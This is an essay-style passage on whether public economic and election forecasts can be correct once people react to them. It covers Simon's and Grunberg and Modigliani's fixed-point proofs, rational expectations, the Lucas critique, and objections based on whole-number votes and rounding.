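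Rummens and Cuypers use this distinction to find a mistake in Scriven's proof. The predictor's information can imply what the chooser will do, even though no predictor inside the world can draw that conclusion without making it false. In a deterministic universe, the chooser's action is fixed all along. Rummens and Cuypers therefore reject Scriven's phrase "essential unpredictability".

They also consider the general case, where the device's output is some function *f* of the prediction, so a correct prediction must satisfy *P* = *f*(*P*). This is the fixed-point condition *R*(*P*) = *P*, with *f* in place of *R*. They mention one case with a solution, a "fatalist" device that always does what is written on the slip, but they call it exceptional and expect most such equations to have no solution.

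That seems too pessimistic even for a choice between 0 and 1. A device can respond to the slip in only four ways: always output 0, always output 1, copy the slip or contradict it. Only the last leaves the predictor without a correct answer. This count doesn't show how common each kind of device is, but nothing in the equation makes the contrary one typical. Wheat prices can also take many values between two extremes, such as $5 and $7, which gives the forecaster more room.

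### MacKay and Popper

The brain scientist Donald MacKay argued from 1960 onwards that a person's free choice is "logically indeterminate" until they make it, even if their brain is a deterministic machine. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of a woman's brain and predicts from it that she will order tea. Her beliefs depend on the state of her brain, so if she comes to believe the prediction, her brain no longer matches the description. The scientist might be able to adjust the description so that it would be accurate if she believed it. But it would then be inaccurate if she didn't, so she wouldn't be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that she is not unconditionally bound to believe any prediction of her choice.

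In Rummens and Cuypers's account, MacKay counts a prediction as true only if its truth doesn't depend on whether the person it describes hears or believes it. They find this implausible, because events often depend on what people heard and believed beforehand. The $6 wheat forecast fails MacKay's test, since wheat sells for $6 only if growers believe the forecast. But the economist wanted a forecast that growers could believe and then find accurate, and the $6 forecast meets that requirement. MacKay himself allows for such a forecast when he lets the scientist adjust the description.

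In a 1950 paper, Popper considered a machine that tries to predict its own future. To do this perfectly, it would need a complete description of itself, including the part that stores the description. Popper also used Kurt Gödel's theorem that certain formal systems cannot prove their own consistency. He argued that a machine can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then hold.

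Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a computer that responds to every such question with an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict. They add that Popper seems to admit that his arguments are not fully convincing. Even if Popper's arguments succeeded, they would not rule out the wheat forecast. The economist has to work out what growers will do after each possible announcement, which doesn't require a complete description of the economist's own brain.

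Scriven described Popper's subject as the limits of computers, MacKay's as the limits of belief, and his own as the limits of inference. In a letter, the cosmologist John Barrow (1998) wrote that Popper's and MacKay's theorems forbid the kind of prediction that Simon claimed was possible, and blamed Simon's mathematics for the conflict. Whether or not Simon's mathematics was sound, the theorems don't rule out such predictions. A forecast can still come true after people react to it, even if they are free to reject it and the forecaster can't fully predict themselves.

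### What the regress leaves open

Perdomo notes that Simon, in his 1954 paper, said he had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek's "Scientism and the Study of Society" (1944). Hayek had run the business-cycle institute in Vienna that Morgenstern later took over. Palacio-Vera describes both 1954 proofs as responses to the literature that followed Merton's essay on self-fulfilling prophecies, but the source Simon named is four years older than that essay.

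Morgenstern's argument goes wrong at premise 5. A corrected forecast provokes a new reaction, but this makes the forecast wrong only if the correction was too large or too small. Growers also react only once, to the published number, because they never see the economist's earlier drafts.

Nor does it matter that the corrections never end. In the wheat market, where the price is 9 − 0.5*P* after a forecast of *P*, an economist who starts from $5 and corrects on paper gets

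5 + 1.50 − 0.75 + 0.375 − 0.1875 + …

Each correction is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction. The infinitely many corrections add up to exactly $1, so the forecasts converge to $6. If an economist publishes $6, the forecast will be correct.

In other markets the corrections never settle down, but a correct forecast may still exist. If growers react twice as strongly, an economist who starts from $4 will correct the forecast to $8, then back to $4, and so on forever. The same thing happens in the market where all growers switch crops at $6. Yet $6 is a correct public forecast in the first market, while the second has none. To tell the two markets apart, the economist would have to ask what growers would do if the forecast were $6, which the corrections never reach.

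## Simon's proof for election forecasts

In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), the American social scientist Herbert Simon avoided the regress of corrections by considering every vote share a pollster could forecast, together with the result that would follow each forecast. He concluded that at least one forecast always matches its own result, provided the voters' reaction has no jumps. In principle, then, a pollster can publish a correct forecast however strongly voters react to it.

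Simon's proof mattered to philosophers of science as well as to pollsters. *Unity of science* is the view that the social sciences are not fundamentally different from physics. According to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), critics of this view have often argued that social research interferes with what it studies and so makes accurate prediction impossible. Simon's proof, if correct, would answer that argument, but the article sets out to refute the proof.

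### Why votes might follow the polls

Simon assumed that the share of the vote a candidate gets, R, depends on the share the pollster publishes, P. Voters who see the forecast may switch sides, stay at home or turn out when they otherwise wouldn't have. R may rise as P rises (a bandwagon effect) or fall (an underdog effect).

Simon's proof works whatever the voters' motives are. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness.

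Following the polls can also be rational. When Walter Mondale trailed Ronald Reagan badly before the 1984 US presidential election, he said, "Polls do not vote, people vote." Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, took this as a sign that Mondale believed a lead in the polls could win Reagan more votes, and suggested how it might.

In Cukierman's model, voters care about the candidates' ability as well as their positions, but only some voters know how able the candidates are. The others try to infer it from the polls, which partly reflect what the informed voters know. But a candidate may be ahead either because informed voters think the candidate able or because public opinion has moved towards the candidate's position, and uninformed voters can't tell which. If opinion shifts to the right, they take part of the right-wing candidate's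 lead as evidence of ability, so some of them vote for that candidate. The candidate then wins by more than if there had been no polls or if everyone had known the candidates' abilities.

### The proof

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The reader draws a square with forecasts from 0 to 100 per cent along the bottom and results up the side, then adds the diagonal where forecast and result are equal.

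The result that follows a forecast of 0 is a point on the left edge of the square, and the result that follows a forecast of 100 is a point on the right edge. The first point can't be below the diagonal, because the diagonal starts at the bottom of the square. The second can't be above it, because the diagonal ends at the top. Any unbroken line that joins the two points and stays within the square must touch the diagonal somewhere, however much it rises and falls. The forecast at that point is a correct public forecast, because it equals the result.

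To put the proof in symbols, write shares as fractions, so that 1 means 100 per cent, and consider the gap between result and forecast, R(P) − P. Since no share is below 0 or above 1,

R(0) − 0 ≥ 0 and R(1) − 1 ≤ 0

If the gap is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise, the gap is positive at the left end and negative at the right end. If it changes continuously, it must be zero at some point in between. At that point, R(P) = P.

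This last step is the intermediate value theorem, which we can prove by repeated halving. We first check the gap at the midpoint, P = 0.5. If it is zero, the search is over. If it is positive, we keep the right half of the interval, and if it is negative, we keep the left half. In both cases the gap is still positive at the left end of the remaining interval and negative at the right end.

Unless the search ends early, the intervals shrink toward a single forecast, where the gap must be zero. If the gap there were positive, continuity would make it positive at all nearby forecasts, but these include right ends of intervals, where it is negative. The same argument rules out a negative gap, because the nearby forecasts also include left ends, where the gap is positive.

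Simon relied on a theorem more general than a single vote share requires. Around 1910, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that if a continuous function maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself, it leaves at least one point where it is. (A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set has no holes or dents.) For one vote share, the set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the theorem reduces to the pencil argument.

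The general theorem also covers races with more candidates. With three candidates, the possible results fill a triangle, with each corner representing one candidate winning every vote. Each forecast and the result that follows it are points in this triangle. If the result varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast matches the result it produces. This is much harder to prove than the two-candidate case, where it is enough to show that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

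### A candidate with 52 per cent

Suppose a pollster finds that a candidate has the support of 52 per cent of voters, and that this is the share the candidate would get if the pollster published nothing. Voters had assumed that the race was even. Consider two versions of this election, with invented reactions. In the first there is an underdog effect, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 costs the candidate a point and a half:

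R(P) = 0.52 − 1.5(P − 0.5)

In the second there is a bandwagon effect, and each point above 50 gains the candidate six tenths of a point:

R(P) = 0.52 + 0.6(P − 0.5)

The table gives the results in per cent.

| Published forecast | Result with the underdog effect | Result with the bandwagon effect |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 59.5 | 49 |
| 50 | 52 | 52 |
| 50.8 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| 52 | 49 | 53.2 |
| 55 | 44.5 | 55 |

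If the pollster publishes the measured 52 per cent in the underdog election, the candidate gets 49 per cent and loses. If the pollster publishes 50.8 per cent instead, the candidate gets exactly that share and wins. In the bandwagon election, a forecast of 52 per cent is right about the winner but 1.2 points too low. The correct public forecast is 55 per cent.

To find the correct forecasts, set R(P) equal to P and solve for P. If the curve is a straight line with slope b, the forecast's lead over 50 has to be the measured lead divided by 1 − b. The measured lead is 2 points, so the correct lead is 2/2.5 = 0.8 points in the underdog election and 2/0.4 = 5 points in the bandwagon election. As long as b is below 1, the candidate who is ahead in the private forecast is also ahead in the correct public one. (Steeper bandwagons can have several correct forecasts.)

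Publishing the measured figure is less safe. After a forecast of 52, the candidate finishes 2(1 + b) points above 50, and so loses if b is below −1. This happens when an underdog effect lowers the candidate's vote by more than one point for each point above 50 in the forecast. A bandwagon effect only increases the winner's margin.

The underdog formula can't be right for all forecasts, because it gives the candidate 127 per cent of the vote after a forecast of 0 and −23 per cent after a forecast of 100. The real curve has to flatten out to stay within the square. Suppose it stays at 100 per cent for forecasts below 18, stays at 0 for forecasts above about 84.7, and follows the formula in between. This curve is continuous and stays within the square, so the proof applies to it, and it still crosses the diagonal at 50.8.

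Step-by-step corrections starting from 52 would never find that crossing, because they would end up alternating between 100 and 0. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it, because the pollster only has to work out whether the result would be above or below each forecast tried. After ten halvings, the remaining interval is about a tenth of a point wide.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires the result to be bounded, as a vote share always is. If a candidate always did one point better than forecast, no forecast could be correct, even though the reaction would be continuous. But a candidate forecast to get 100 per cent can't get 101, so the reaction can't follow this rule for every forecast. The proof also assumes that the reaction is continuous, which critics have disputed, partly because votes come in whole numbers.

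The pollster must also forecast a share of the vote, not just a winner. Suppose the pollster announces only a name, and the named candidate then loses three points. If the pollster names the candidate with 52 per cent, that candidate falls to 49 and loses. If the pollster names the rival, who has 48 per cent, the rival falls to 45 and loses. Neither announcement can be correct, just as no newspaper could correctly name the station where Holmes would get off. The proof needs a continuous curve across a range of possible forecasts, and here there are only two.

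Even when a correct forecast exists, it may be useless. Palacio-Vera imagines a group in which everybody does what they expect the others to do. A forecaster announces that seven eighths of the group will cooperate, but knows that people won't fully believe this and privately expects half that share, seven sixteenths, which turns out to be right. Palacio-Vera concludes that no correct public forecast is possible here. But if the actual share is always half the announced one, then R(P) = P/2, which is continuous and bounded, so it must have a fixed point. That point is zero, so the only correct public forecast is that nobody will cooperate.

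To calculate a correct forecast, the pollster has to know how people will react to it, as the wheat economist did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the 1954 theory also assumes a perfect private forecast is possible. Real surveys have errors, but in the example, publishing the forecast does not make the error larger. If the candidate's true support in the bandwagon election is 51 per cent and the pollster measures 52, the pollster will publish 55 and the candidate will get 54. The forecast is one point too high, as it would have been if the pollster had kept the 52 private.

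Adjusting a forecast for voters' reaction can make it less accurate if the pollster misjudges the size of that reaction. Suppose the measured 52 per cent is right, but each published point above 50 gains the candidate only 0.3 points, not 0.6. If the pollster publishes 55, the candidate gets 53.5, so the forecast is 1.5 points too high. The unadjusted forecast of 52 would have been only 0.6 points too low. Publishing 55 is more accurate than publishing 52 only if the true gain per point is between about 0.43 and 1. A pollster who knows there is some bandwagon effect but has little idea of its size may do better to publish the measured figure.

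### Publishing a number that nobody measured

The pollster measured 52 per cent support in both elections, but the correct public forecast is 55 per cent in the bandwagon election and 50.8 per cent in the other. Whether publishing these figures is honest depends partly on how the pollster labels them. In the bandwagon election, the pollster would be wrong to say that 55 per cent of voters support the candidate at the time of publication, but right to say that the candidate will get 55 per cent.

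The pollster could publish the candidate's present support as well as the forecast, but voters might then react differently. Suppose the pollster announces that 52 per cent support the candidate now and that 55 per cent will vote for the candidate on the day. If voters react only to the expected result, it will be 55 per cent, as announced. If they react only to the present support, the result will be 53.2 per cent, and the pollster should have forecast that instead. The forecast would then be as easy to get right as a forecast of a comet's path, because nobody would react to it.

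A related problem arises when voters use polls to learn what other voters know, as they do in Cukierman's model. If they found out that the pollster had adjusted 52 to 55, they could work back to 52 and react to that. The reaction function the pollster used to arrive at 55 would then no longer describe their behavior. So the pollster needs to know how voters react to adjusted forecasts, which may depend on whether they know about the adjustment.

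Adjusting the forecast to make it correct also changes how much the pollster influences the election. In the bandwagon election, publishing the measured figure adds 1.2 points to the candidate's vote, while publishing the correct forecast adds 3. In the underdog election, publishing the measured figure lowers the candidate's vote by 3 points and the candidate loses, while publishing the correct forecast lowers it by only 1.2 points and the candidate still wins. A pollster who had to publish one of the two, and wanted to influence the vote as little as possible, would publish the measured figure in the bandwagon election and the correct forecast in the underdog election.

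A pollster who knows enough to publish a correct forecast also knows enough to manipulate the result. In the underdog election, any forecast above about 51.3 per cent makes the candidate lose, so a pollster who prefers the rival can publish the measured 52 per cent and defend it as an honest report of the survey. In the bandwagon election, the same pollster would have to publish a figure below about 46.7 per cent to make the candidate lose, and that would contradict the survey result.

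A rule that pollsters must publish what they measured would therefore prevent the manipulation in the bandwagon election but allow it in the underdog election. A rule that forecasts must match the result would prevent it in both, because the candidate wins after either correct forecast. But that rule would require pollsters to publish a number they didn't find in any survey.

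## Grunberg and Modigliani's proof for price forecasts

In the same year as Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani also used Brouwer's theorem to prove that a public forecast of a price can be correct. A vote share lies between 0 and 100 per cent by definition, but a price depends on how much suppliers produce, which depends on what they expect to earn. Their proof therefore starts from a model of a market.

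Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the economist can make a correct private forecast. In their model, the economist does this by solving together the equations for what buyers want, what suppliers produce and what price suppliers expect. Publishing a forecast P changes only the price that suppliers expect. The economist can therefore put any P into the equation for that expected price and solve the system again to find R(P), the price that would result from publishing P. If the price stays within bounds and the reaction function R has no jumps, at least one forecast satisfies R(P) = P.

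This answers Morgenstern's demand that the forecaster also predict the reaction to the forecast, because predicting that reaction is another private forecasting problem. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions".

Grunberg and Modigliani's starting assumption requires an economist whose theory holds even for expectations that growers have never had. The ability to make correct private forecasts is not enough. Suppose growers expect the same price every year and the harvest always sells for the same lower price. An economist who has only read the price records can make a correct private forecast every year without knowing what growers would do if they expected a different price.

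### A crop market

Take a crop that nobody can store. At a price of p dollars a sack, buyers want 100 − 2p thousand sacks. Growers decide how much to sow months before the harvest, and they produce 10 + e thousand sacks if they expect a price of e dollars. The harvest price is the one at which buyers take the whole crop:

100 − 2p = 10 + e, so p = 45 − e/2

Without a published forecast, growers expect $40 and produce 50,000 sacks, which sell for $25, so $25 is the correct private forecast. If the economist publishes that forecast and growers believe it, they produce only 35,000 sacks, and the price is $32.50. If the economist instead publishes $30, they produce 40,000 sacks, which sell for $30, as forecast.

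The market also meets the conditions of the proof. The price can't be negative, and nobody buys at $50, so the economist only has to consider forecasts from $0 to $50. As the forecast rises from $0 to $50, the resulting price falls smoothly from $45 to $20.

### Several prices at once

Growers often choose between crops, so a forecast for one crop can change the price of another. Suppose they can sow a second crop on the same land, and buyers want 100 − 2p thousand sacks of that one too. Each extra dollar that growers expect for either crop leads them to produce a thousand more sacks of it and 500 fewer of the other:

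supply = 20 + (its own expected price) − ½ (the other crop's expected price)

If growers expect $20 for the second crop, the supply of the first is 10 + e, as before, and the correct forecast for it is again $30. The same reasoning gives $30 for the second crop if growers expect $20 for the first. But if the economist publishes both figures, growers produce 35,000 sacks of each crop and both sell for $32.50, because each forecast was correct only if growers expected $20 for the other crop. The correct pair of forecasts is $32 for each crop.

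As in an election with three candidates, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one correct pair of forecasts if the reaction to them is continuous. This holds for any number of prices and quantities if all of them are bounded, and the economist has to solve for them together.

### Forecasts that growers only partly believe

The same proof covers growers who only partly believe the forecast, because partial belief changes only the equation for the price they expect. In the single-crop example, suppose growers move halfway from their old expectation of $40 towards the published forecast, P. They then expect a price of 20 + P/2, the harvest price is 35 − P/4, and the correct public forecast is $28. The table gives the harvest price for three forecasts and three degrees of belief.

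| Published forecast | Growers ignore it | Growers move halfway | Growers fully believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $25 | $28.75 | $32.50 |
| $28 | $25 | $28 | $31 |
| $30 | $25 | $27.50 | $30 |

Each of the three forecasts is correct for one degree of belief and wrong for the other two. So an economist who knows everything about the crop but not how much growers believe the forecast can't tell which one to publish. The safest choice is $28, which would be off by at most $3, whereas $30 could be off by $5 and $25 by $7.50.

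How much growers trust a forecast may also depend on the price it predicts. Suppose they expect $40 and give full weight to a forecast of $40, but 5 percentage points less weight for every dollar the forecast is below $40. The correct forecast is then about $27.30, and growers give it a weight of only 37 per cent. To find it, the economist has to know how trust falls as the forecast becomes more surprising.

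Palacio-Vera argues that the forecaster can sometimes do without this knowledge. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them are hermits, like the drivers who each want the emptier road, the outcome usually settles at a level that doesn't depend on what they first believed. In the crop market, growers who ignore forecasts and always expect last year's price get $25, then $32.50, then $28.75, and so on towards $30. A forecast that the price will eventually settle at $30 is therefore correct even if nobody believes it, but this year's harvest price still depends on what growers believe this spring.

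Palacio-Vera finds that if everybody is a tracker, like the depositors in a bank run, a public forecast can be correct even when no private one can. The outcome depends only on what people expect, and their expectations can shift without warning, so the forecaster has nothing to base a private forecast on. But any public forecast comes true if everyone believes it. Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the obstacle to a correct public forecast was making the private one, but in this case it is the forecaster's credibility.

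### Forecasting the same market every year

Economists returned to the problem in the early 1960s. Devletoglou (1961), in *Correct Public Prediction and the Stability of Equilibrium*, connected it with the question of whether markets settle down, and Kemp (1962) wrote about it in *Economic forecasting when the subject of the forecast is influenced by the forecast*. Rothschild (1964), in *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting*, moved it into the cobweb model, in which a high price one year leads growers to produce too much for the next. (On a graph, the path of prices and quantities looks like a cobweb.)

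According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that perfect public forecasts let the price approach equilibrium in smaller and smaller swings, provided the market is stable enough. If the forecasts are imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether suppliers believe them fully or only partly.

The crop market behaves the same way. Suppose that each year growers expect a price midway between the previous year's price and the published forecast, and that last year's price was $40. The correct forecasts for the next three years are $28, $30.40 and $29.92, so the price gets close to $30 much faster than it would without forecasts. If the economist's forecast is always $2 too high, the price settles at about $29.67, only 33 cents below $30.

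### Rational expectations

In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the economist finds the fixed point and announces it. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), Muth assumed that the growers' average expectation is already at the fixed point. He had worked with Modigliani and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and the three wrote a book on production planning with Charles Holt.

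Muth proposed that firms' expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory", and he called such expectations rational. In the crop market, the theory predicts a price of 45 − e/2 if growers expect e. The two are equal only if

e = 45 − e/2

which gives $30. The economist solved the same equation to find the correct public forecast. Muth turned it into a hypothesis about what growers believe. He did not claim that they solve equations or that they all expect the same price. Some may expect $22 and others $38, and bad weather may push the price above $30 in any one year, as long as the average expectation is right on average.

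If growers already expect $30, they learn nothing from a published forecast of $30. For this reason, Muth wrote that a "public prediction" in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect on the economy unless it was based on inside information. He added that this did not quite make economics worthless, because a single firm's expectations could still be less accurate than the theory.

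His main argument for the hypothesis was that mistaken expectations create opportunities for profit. When growers expect $40 and the price is $25, someone who understands the market can make money by running a farm or by selling forecasts to growers. Suppose an economist sells correct forecasts to half the growers while the others still expect $40. The average expectation moves halfway towards the forecast, so the price is $28, as it was when all growers half believed the forecast. If every grower subscribes, the price is $30. After that, growers who expect $30 every year have no reason to renew their subscriptions.

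This argument shows that mistakes are costly, but not how quickly growers correct them. It also requires someone to have found the right theory. Hoover and Young (2013) published a panel discussion for the fiftieth anniversary of Muth's paper as *Rational Expectations*. In it, the economist Neil Wallace recalled Muth's rule as "model the agents as if they know the model" and wondered whether it could be reconciled with the fact that somebody has to discover the model. He regarded rational expectations as an equilibrium concept, meaning a condition that beliefs and outcomes satisfy together. On that reading, the hypothesis describes the equilibrium but doesn't explain how growers reach it.

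Muth also had some evidence against the cobweb model. If growers expect last year's price, they expect a high price just as a large harvest is about to lower it, so expectations and outcomes should move in opposite directions. In several surveys of firms, they moved in the same direction, although firms underestimated the size of the changes. Cycles in hog prices were also longer than the cobweb model implied. Muth warned that lasting shocks to supply could make this comparison less clear, and he found large differences between the expectations of individual firms.

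The two models lead to opposite conclusions about public forecasting. Two agricultural economists, Dean and Heady, had proposed that the government publish more forecasts to steady hog prices. If farmers expect last year's price, these forecasts could be valuable. If farmers' expectations are rational, the forecasts will do little unless the government knows something that farmers don't.

Economists were slow to adopt Muth's idea. Hoover searched an archive of academic journals for the term "rational expectations" and found it in 38 papers from the 1960s and 3,150 from the 1980s. Poitras's history of cobweb theory centres on the move from naive to adaptive to rational expectations.

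### Forecasts that reveal what the forecaster knows

Muth's exception for inside information applies to most forecasts worth publishing, since people consult forecasters who know something they don't. But readers of such a forecast can learn the forecaster's information as well as the predicted price.

Suppose the price is $30 in a normal year and $36 in a drought. If growers know a drought is coming, however, they irrigate, bring in a normal harvest and sell it for $30. Only the economist can predict droughts, but the growers know how the economist makes forecasts. If the economist publishes $30 in normal years and $36 before a drought, growers who read "$36" irrigate, and the price is $30. If the economist publishes $30 every year, growers get no warning of droughts, and the price in a drought is $36. No rule for turning the weather data into a price forecast is correct in both kinds of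 year.

Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply here because growers' reaction to the forecast has a jump. Before a drought, growers learn nothing from a forecast of $30, but they can infer the drought from a forecast of $30.01. The economist can avoid the problem by ignoring the weather data. If a third of all years are droughts and growers don't irrigate at those odds, a forecast of an average price of $32 over the years is correct.

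Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, proved a general result of this kind for a model of a whole economy in which traders face uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. This seriously limits the 1954 proof. A forecaster may have to choose between using all the available data and publishing a forecast that remains correct once people have read it.

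### The Lucas critique

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used the same feedback to criticise the models with which economists advised governments. Economists had fitted these models' equations for consumption, investment, prices and wages to past data. To compare two policies, they put each one into the model, left the other equations unchanged and calculated the results.

Lucas objected that the equations describe people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes the equations. This argument, now called the Lucas critique, applies even to a model that perfectly describes behaviour under the old policy.

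Suppose the crop price has been $30 for years. An economist fits the equation "supply = 10 + last year's price", with supply in thousands of sacks, and it has been right every year. The government then announces that it will buy 15,000 sacks at every harvest. According to the equation, growers will still produce 40,000 sacks and the price will rise to $37.50. But if growers read the announcement and work out its effect on the price, they will expect $35, produce 45,000 sacks and sell them for $35. The economist could not have learned from the old data that supply depends on the expected price rather than last year's price, because the two had always been the same.

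Lucas gave a numerical example about tax credits for firms that invest in equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected every change to be permanent. But governments use the credits to fight recessions, and firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas calculated the effect of a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. It would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, and a frequent but always brief credit would raise it about 7 times as much. He assumed that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and acknowledged that more realistic delays would probably make the first figure somewhat smaller.

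He applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, suppliers see the price of their own product before they learn what has happened to other prices. When inflation is higher than they expected, they mistake part of it for a rise in their product's price relative to others, and produce more. As long as average inflation stays the same, inflation and output have a steady link in the data. But if the government permanently raises inflation to exploit this link, suppliers come to expect the higher rate, and output returns to normal. The extra output depends on the size of the surprise, as does the effect of a published forecast.

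Lucas accepted that the models of the time made good short-term forecasts. Economists kept adjusting the equations to correct for recent errors, and people usually change their habits slowly, so an equation fitted to recent years may well hold for the next one. But he argued that this success did not show that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a correct private forecast does not prove that the economist knows how people will react to a public one.

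Lucas thought economists could still estimate the effects of a policy that follows a fixed and well-understood rule, because people's expectations can take the rule into account. He saw no way to estimate the effects of a policy that depends on fooling people. His approach has the same weakness as Muth's hypothesis, since it works only if people understand the rule about as well as the economist does.

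Sometimes the government reacts to a forecast. In *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a decision maker acts on a forecast, and the action changes the outcome the forecaster was trying to predict. For example, if a central bank's staff forecast 5 per cent inflation, the bank may raise interest rates and bring inflation down to 3 per cent. An economist comparing the forecast with the outcome would record an error of two percentage points, even if inflation would have been 5 per cent without the rate rise. *Forecasting with Feedback* concludes that such reactions pose a problem for the usual tests of whether forecasters are rational.

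## Objections to the proofs: counted votes, rounded numbers and hostile readers

Grunberg and Modigliani thought that the world normally meets the two conditions of their proof, that outcomes are bounded and that the reaction to a forecast has no jumps. Critics have mostly attacked the second condition. Harel calls the theorem "logically impeccable" and concludes that critics can challenge only its assumptions. But the proofs never showed that the conditions are necessary, so a correct forecast can exist even where one of them fails. Where no forecast is exactly right, one may still be close enough to be useful, though some of the objections rule out even roughly correct forecasts.

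### Votes come in whole numbers

In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had treated a candidate's share of the vote as a continuous quantity, although voters come in whole numbers. Harel illustrates the objection with a mayoral election in a town that has ten voters and two candidates. A candidate's share can take only eleven values, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, so nobody can win 25 per cent. These values form separate points rather than the continuous curve that Simon's proof needs.

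Suppose one candidate gets 6 votes after a forecast of 5 or fewer, and 4 votes after a forecast of 6 or more. The result stays within bounds, but no forecast is correct, although a forecast of 5 misses by only one vote. Aubert was right that Simon's proof does not guarantee an exactly correct forecast in a real election.

Simon replied to Aubert the same year, but the dispute continued. In 1998 John Barrow dismissed Simon's argument in his book *Impossibility*, saying that it rested on a mathematical assumption that does not hold. The economist Steven Durlauf, in his review *Taking it to the limits* (Times Higher Education, 1998), wrote that this "completely misses the point". He said that Simon had set out to show that publishing a poll is logically consistent with the poll's being accurate, and that the assumption Barrow criticised makes no difference to that. He added that Simon's analysis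 was a precursor of the work on rational expectations. Barrow answered, in the letter that also cited Popper and MacKay, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Simon was right that a public forecast can be accurate, and one example is enough to show it. If the candidate gets 7 votes after a forecast of 5 or fewer and 6 votes after a forecast of 6 or more, the voters react to the forecast and a forecast of 6 is still correct. But Simon meant his proof to cover every reaction without jumps, and Barrow was right that it does not cover votes counted in whole numbers. Neither of them discussed how far off the best forecast has to be when the theorem doesn't apply.

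### How large the smallest error can be

Let R(k) be the number of votes the candidate gets after a forecast of k votes. Suppose that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than L votes. In the ten-voter town, L is 2.

A forecast of 0 can't be too high, and a forecast that gives the candidate every vote can't be too low. If 0 is exactly right, the search is over. Otherwise 0 is too low, and a pollster who goes up from there one vote at a time must reach a first forecast that is not too low. Call it k + 1, so that k is the last forecast that is too low. The forecast k misses by R(k) − k votes, and the forecast k + 1 misses by (k + 1) − R(k + 1) votes. The two errors add up to

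1 + R(k) − R(k + 1)

which is at most L + 1. The smaller of the two errors is therefore at most (L + 1)/2.

In the ten-voter town the two forecasts are 5 and 6, and their errors are one vote and two votes. The same reasoning makes Aubert's objection almost harmless in an electorate of a million. Suppose an underdog effect reduces the candidate's result by a vote and a half for each extra vote in the forecast. After rounding to whole votes, L is 2, so some forecast misses by at most a vote and a half. Errors also come in whole votes, so that forecast misses by at most one vote in a million.

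The bound is looser when many people react at the same point. If 5,000 of the million voters stay at home once the forecast passes 55 per cent, L can be 5,000 or slightly more, and the best forecast may be off by about 2,500 votes, or a quarter of a percentage point. An error of that size would matter only in a very close race.

Barrow's statement is true of Brouwer's theorem applied directly, but with more than two candidates the theorem can still be used indirectly for whole votes. The possible forecasts for three candidates form a triangular grid, in which neighbouring points differ by one vote moved from one candidate to another. Filling the gaps between points with averages of the results at neighbouring points makes the reaction continuous, so the theorem guarantees a fixed point in one of the grid's small triangles. If moving one vote in the forecast changes no candidate's result by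 more than L votes, then a forecast at any corner of that triangle misses each candidate's result by at most L + 1 votes.

### Reactions that never fall

Even if the result jumps, some forecast is exactly right as long as the result never falls when the forecast rises. In that case R(k + 1) is at least R(k), so the sum of the two errors, 1 + R(k) − R(k + 1), is at most one vote. The forecast k is too low by at least one vote, so the other error is zero and k + 1 is exactly right.

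Suppose the ten voters like to back a winner, and the candidate gets 4 votes after a forecast of 5 or fewer and 7 votes after a forecast of 6 or more. The result jumps by three votes between forecasts of 5 and 6, yet forecasts of 4 and 7 are both correct.

The logician Alfred Tarski published a general theorem of this kind in 1955. For a single forecast, it implies that a reaction has a fixed point if it stays within bounds and never falls as the forecast rises, even if it has jumps or the quantity comes in whole numbers. On the graph, the curve could get past the diagonal without touching it only by jumping downwards, which a curve that never falls can't do.

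Tarski's theorem also applies to several quantities at once, as long as a higher forecast for one of them never lowers any of the outcomes. Forecasts of withdrawals at five banks could meet this condition if bad news about one bank makes depositors at all five more nervous. Vote shares for three candidates can meet it only if nobody reacts to the forecasts, because the shares add up to 100% and one can't rise unless another falls.

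The objection from whole numbers applies only where a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as with an underdog effect or in the wheat market.

### Rounded figures

A pollster might try to avoid whole numbers by forecasting an average. Suppose each of the ten voters has a 60 per cent chance of voting for the candidate after a forecast of 5 or fewer votes, and a 40 per cent chance after a forecast of 6 or more. Between 5 and 6, the chance falls at a steady rate. The expected number of votes can then be a fraction, and the correct public forecast is 5⅓. The candidate can't get 5⅓ votes in a single election, but would average that many if the town could repeat the election many times.

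This works only if voters notice the difference between 5 and 5⅓. Audun Øfsti and Dag Østerberg, who also set out to refute Simon's proof in 1982, pointed out that people publish and read election forecasts as rounded figures. In Harel's example, a newspaper reports a forecast of 42.8752 per cent as 42.9 or 43, and most readers would take it for 43 even if the newspaper printed every digit. Every forecast that readers round to 43 then has the same effect, and the election result may jump when the forecast reaches 43.5.

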